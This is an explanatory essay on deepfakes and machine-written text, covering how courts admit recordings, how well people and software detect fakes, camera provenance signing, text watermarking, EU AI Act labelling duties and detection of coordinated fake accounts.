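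Courts can function without trustworthy video, as they did for centuries before cameras existed. But they made many mistakes in that time, and recordings can correct some of the errors that human judgement makes. Rini's example is the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. Witnesses in the large crowd disagreed about what they had seen and where the shots had come from, and a bystander's film gave investigators an independent way to compare their accounts. The film couldn't have served that purpose if it had been no more reliable than a witness.

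In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video that supposedly showed a witness giving testimony. The judge noticed the monotone voice and repeated facial expressions and concluded that the video was a deepfake. She dismissed the case in September 2025.

The punishment was severe enough to deter other people who might be caught. But the case is less reassuring about whether courts can cope with fakes, because the judge caught this one by noticing flaws that a better generator would not have produced. The known courtroom deepfakes, like the known propaganda operations, are the ones that failed.

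American federal courts set a fairly low bar for admitting a recording. The party offering it must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. For a voice recording, testimony from a witness who knows the speaker and recognises the voice can be enough. Voice cloning makes that test much weaker, since a mother may honestly mistake a clone of her son's voice for the real one. The same reasonable-jury standard covers emails and screenshots of messages, which people could forge easily well before AI.

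In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses, for example when a party offers a program's analysis without an expert to explain it. The proposal covers evidence acknowledged to be machine-generated, so it does little about deepfakes passed off as ordinary recordings.

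The committee responsible for the evidence rules had also drafted a provision for suspected deepfakes, but it kept this in reserve instead of publishing it with Rule 707. Under the draft, a party who called a recording fake would have to offer enough evidence to support that claim. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not.

The order of those two steps matters for the liar's dividend. If a bare accusation were enough to shift the burden, every guilty defendant facing a damaging video would have a reason to call it fake. Requiring some evidence first blocks that tactic, but it also hurts an innocent person facing an excellent fake, who may have only a denial to offer. A wealthy company can hire a forensic expert and demand the original phone, but a tenant without a lawyer often can't do either, and overstretched judges have little time to do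 it for him. Records of how a file was made could help both sides, if the device kept them.

Outside court, people usually can't question the person who filmed a disputed clip or inspect the phone used to film it. A voter who sees such a clip two days before an election has to decide whom to believe, as voters have always had to do with written accusations.

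## Which fakes are easier to detect, label or rule out?

A fake does less damage if someone can expose it before people act on it. Software now recognises long machine-written texts with very few mistakes, while the video detectors that researchers have tested miss most new fakes that have been through social media. This advantage for text is smaller than it might seem, because a machine-written accusation may still be true, whereas a supposed recording of a bribe is worthless as evidence once someone shows that a generator made it.

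### What people notice

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, showed 501 people 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. People correctly identified 57% of transcripts as real or fabricated, compared with 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio recordings and 86% of videos with sound. Readers can judge only whether the politician would say such a thing, while viewers can also notice an odd pause or a mouth that doesn't fit the words.

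Much of that advantage came from sound, and voice cloning may be reducing it. In a second experiment, Groh and colleagues found that people recognised 83% of deepfakes voiced by actors but only 72% of those with synthetic voices.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested people on five-second clips of someone speaking, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Participants recognised only 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% of the fakes in a collection of swapped and animated faces. They also mistook 24% of the genuine clips for fakes. On an even mix of real and fake clips, they would have been right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

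That is the same score people got on silent video in the earlier experiment, and the new clips were silent too. The speakers and clip lengths differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the new result shows that current generators fool people visually more often than face-swapping did, not that people have lost the advantage they used to get from video with sound.

The average also hides large differences between generators. Participants caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0. When LTX 2.3 started from a frame of real footage, participants judged only 25% of its clips to be fake. They judged about the same share of genuine clips to be fake, so they couldn't tell the two apart. A forger can choose the most convincing generator and then the most convincing of several clips.

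*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) found something similar when it tested 87 people on silent clips of films, history and nature. They recognised 43% of the videos that Google's Veo 3 made from written descriptions, and mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI.

Listeners made the same kind of mistake in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people. The typical participant was right about 67% of the time, and people judged genuine recordings less accurately than most kinds of fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. It also reports that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone, so the pattern from 2022 may still hold.

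Results for still images depend heavily on which images researchers choose. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 judged 85% of portraits correctly. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues), more than 12,500 players of an online game were right 62% of the time on a wider range of pictures. Pavão (2025) deliberately picked difficult cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and accuracy was 54%.

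Ordinary people are worse at detecting AI-generated text than images or voices. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found accuracy clearly above chance in all three results for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. Many of the text studies had fewer than 30 judges, too few to show a modest ability, but larger studies had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 people, who identified AI-written personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time. It also cites evidence that people who use language models for writing every day can recognise AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, so the skill seems to come with practice.

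### What software can recognise

Software reverses the order. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked leading language models who had written each of more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly accused the writer of one human document out of 9,687. Pangram, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and accused nobody. (One member of the team works for Pangram.)

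In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 video detectors on 10,000 clips, compressed repeatedly to imitate reposting on social media. When they allowed each detector to flag 1% of real videos by mistake, the best caught 14% of the fakes.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a platform that checked a million items, of which 10,000 were AI-made.

| Medium | AI-made items caught | Human-made items wrongly flagged |
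|---|---|---|
| Text | 9,700 | About 100 |
| Video | 1,400 | 9,900 |

Seven out of eight flagged videos would be real, so the platform couldn't safely remove them automatically.

The comparison favors text detectors. The documents averaged 751 words, and a short comment gives a detector much less to analyze. The false-alarm rate covers only English. Liu and colleagues also deliberately made their test hard by cropping some clips and changing the speed of others, and they tested only detectors whose code is freely available. Companies may have better ones.

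Text detectors do worse when people and machines share the work. In a smaller sample, the leading detection models recognised as machine prose 77% to 81% of texts that AI had written or edited from a person's ideas. Some of the misses matter little, because the collection included human texts in which AI had changed only a few words. Imitation is a more serious problem. Epoch AI, a research group, gave models five passages by an author and asked them to write in the same style. According to The Decoder, three commercial detectors had missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but their detection rates dropped sharply on the imitations. A propagandist might make fake text similarly hard to detect by giving each invented persona its own writing samples.

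The risk of a false accusation depends on which detector an institution buys. In the same test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human writing as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495 passages written before ChatGPT existed. At that error rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 380 of them.

Checking text also costs more than generating it. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with one of OpenAI's models and $376 with Pangram. Even at the lower price, checking a document costs roughly fifty times as much as generating one of the same length with the cheapest GPT-6 model.

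One problem with video detectors is that they learn from old fakes. The best of nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After they retrained it on clips from one newer generator, it scored above 93 on clips from three of the four commercial generators but only 70 on clips from the fourth. Retraining can help a lot, but forgers may have months to use a new generator before detectors catch up.

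Compression also makes fake video harder to detect. Generators leave faint traces in a video's fine detail, which platforms discard to make files smaller. Liu and colleagues found that five rounds of compression lowered one leading detector's score from 0.93 to about 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Copying a text leaves its words unchanged, so someone has to rewrite it to remove the evidence.

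Detection software doesn't reliably catch the fakes that people miss, either. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), detectors did little better than guessing on 633 AI videos that five reviewers had all taken for real.

The best general-purpose models now detect AI-generated still portraits better than young adults do, but some mislabel far too many real photographs as fake. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 23% of the real photographs fake. A newspaper that relied on it would reject many genuine pictures.

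Once moderators have identified a fake, they can contain a picture or video more easily than text. A platform can reduce the fake picture to a short fingerprint based on its broad pattern of light and dark, then block uploads with a similar fingerprint, including resized copies. A language model can reword a false story for every post, which leaves the platform much less to match. Fingerprinting can't remove copies from private phones, though.

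### How a camera can sign a photograph

An honest photographer can supply evidence of where a picture came from, so that viewers don't have to rely on spotting signs of forgery. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that shows which device or program made the file and how someone edited it. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) recommends this approach, and the best-known standard is C2PA.

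When a photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash, along with details such as the time, using a secret key stored in the camera. The manufacturer supplies a certificate linking that key to a genuine camera. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed even one pixel without recording the edit, the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, such as "cropped", so viewers can follow the file's history.

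The record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and some platforms strip such data from uploads. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that a picture is fake, especially while most genuine pictures don't have one. A forger can also get a valid record for a fake by photographing it on a high-quality screen, since the camera will sign the new picture. A genuine signed photograph of an old explosion can be falsely captioned as a new one, although the signed date would help expose this.

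A photograph is evidence partly because light from the scene reached a sensor, and a camera can certify that this happened. But no device can certify that a person thought of a sentence, and even a keyboard that signed every keystroke would not help much, because someone could retype a chatbot's essay. A newspaper can sign an article, which helps readers detect a counterfeit copy of its website, but the signature shows only who published the words.

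### How a watermark works

A watermark instead marks material as AI-made. An image generator can make tiny changes to many pixels in a pattern that only someone with the right key can find. Unlike a provenance record, the pattern is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Sarfraz and colleagues mention that Google's Veo 3 adds such a watermark to its videos.

Text offers less room to hide a pattern. In one common method, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide its vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before choosing each token. It then slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. In a text of *T* tokens with *g* green ones, the detector calculates

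*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2),

which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce.

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is about 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked text in ten million would reach that level by chance. If someone paraphrases the text and the count falls to 110, *z* is only 1.4, which about one unmarked text in eleven would reach. Length also matters. A 20-token comment with the original 70% share of green tokens has 14, and about 6% of unmarked comments of that length would have at least that many. The short posts that trolls write are therefore the hardest to mark reliably.

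Neither kind of watermark helps if the generator doesn't add one, and a propagandist can run an open model with the watermark switched off. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine but embarrassing photograph by passing it through an AI editing tool that adds a watermark, then citing the watermark as proof of forgery.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that supply generators and to the organisations that publish the results.

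| Medium | Supplier of the generator | Organisation that publishes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Must add a mark that software can read | Must disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for obvious art and satire |
| Text | Must add a mark that software can read | Must disclose text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it |

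These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, though lawmakers gave suppliers of existing generators a few more months to add the marks. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt from marking. A separate rule requires suppliers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious.

The rules for publishers are stricter for deepfakes than for text, which makes sense if the main worry is people mistaking a fake for a recording. The rules do much less to prevent a false consensus, because a troll's comment about a local school may not count as informing the public. A larger weakness, in every medium, is that a Russian intelligence officer or a scam compound won't add a label, and the duty to disclose doesn't cover people acting in a purely personal capacity.

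### Do labels, warnings and lessons help?

The International Panel on the Information Environment's meta-analysis found that labels had variable effects. Readers can't tell from a "made with AI" label whether a claim is false, so this isn't surprising. If a platform labels only the fakes it catches, people may also assume everything else is real. At the detection rate in the video test, about six fakes in seven would go unlabeled.

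Information given beforehand did better in the meta-analysis, reducing the influence of AI-generated misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The larger reduction would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 33rd. That reduction is also bigger than genuine video's credibility advantage over transcripts in the 2021 experiments, so a good warning could matter more than whether the misinformation is text or video.

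A warning can also make people doubt true reports. Tulin and colleagues found that AI literacy videos made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake. Suppose a lesson lowers the share of true reports people believe from 70% to 60%, and the share of false ones from 50% to 40%. People fall for fewer fakes but also reject more real news, and the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. Researchers who measured only belief in fakes would conclude that the lesson had worked.

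Training can do better than this. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) tested American government analysts before and after a 30-minute session in which an expert pointed out patterns in seven real and 50 AI-generated images. The session improved their ability to tell the two apart. But the analysts were professionals with a reason to pay attention, and they took the training in 2024. Lessons about visible flaws become less useful as generators stop making those flaws, but checking who posted a clip and when doesn't depend on the generator.

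### Defences that work for any medium

Some of the best defences don't require anyone to decide whether a message is fake. An employee who rings the finance director on a known number can defeat a forged email, a cloned voice or a faked video call. This takes a few minutes and remains just as effective as generators improve.

Investigators can expose an influence operation by looking at how accounts behave together. Suppose 10,000 news links circulate in a week and two unrelated accounts each share 20 of them at random. On average, they would have 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 links in common. If two accounts have eight in common and posted each link within seconds of each other, coincidence is a poor explanation. But real people don't choose links at random, and members of the same campaign group will share many of the same ones, so investigators have to compare suspicious accounts with ordinary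 supporters of the same cause to avoid accusing genuine activists.

AI agents can vary their wording and timing, which makes networks of fake accounts harder to detect. They still have to promote what the operator wants, so some pattern should remain if the network is large. Looking for these patterns works best against floods of posts, the harm people most often fear from fake text. It does little against a single forged memo or recording, which doesn't need a network of fake accounts.

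Writing style may also help investigators tell which company's model produced a text, and so whose records to ask for. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all texts generated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of texts from eight other developers. The same model could often identify human writers. Without searching the web, it worked out who wrote 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews of scientific papers, and named the usernames behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. This ability could help expose a paid troll who also writes under a real name, but a government could use it just as easily to find an anonymous critic.
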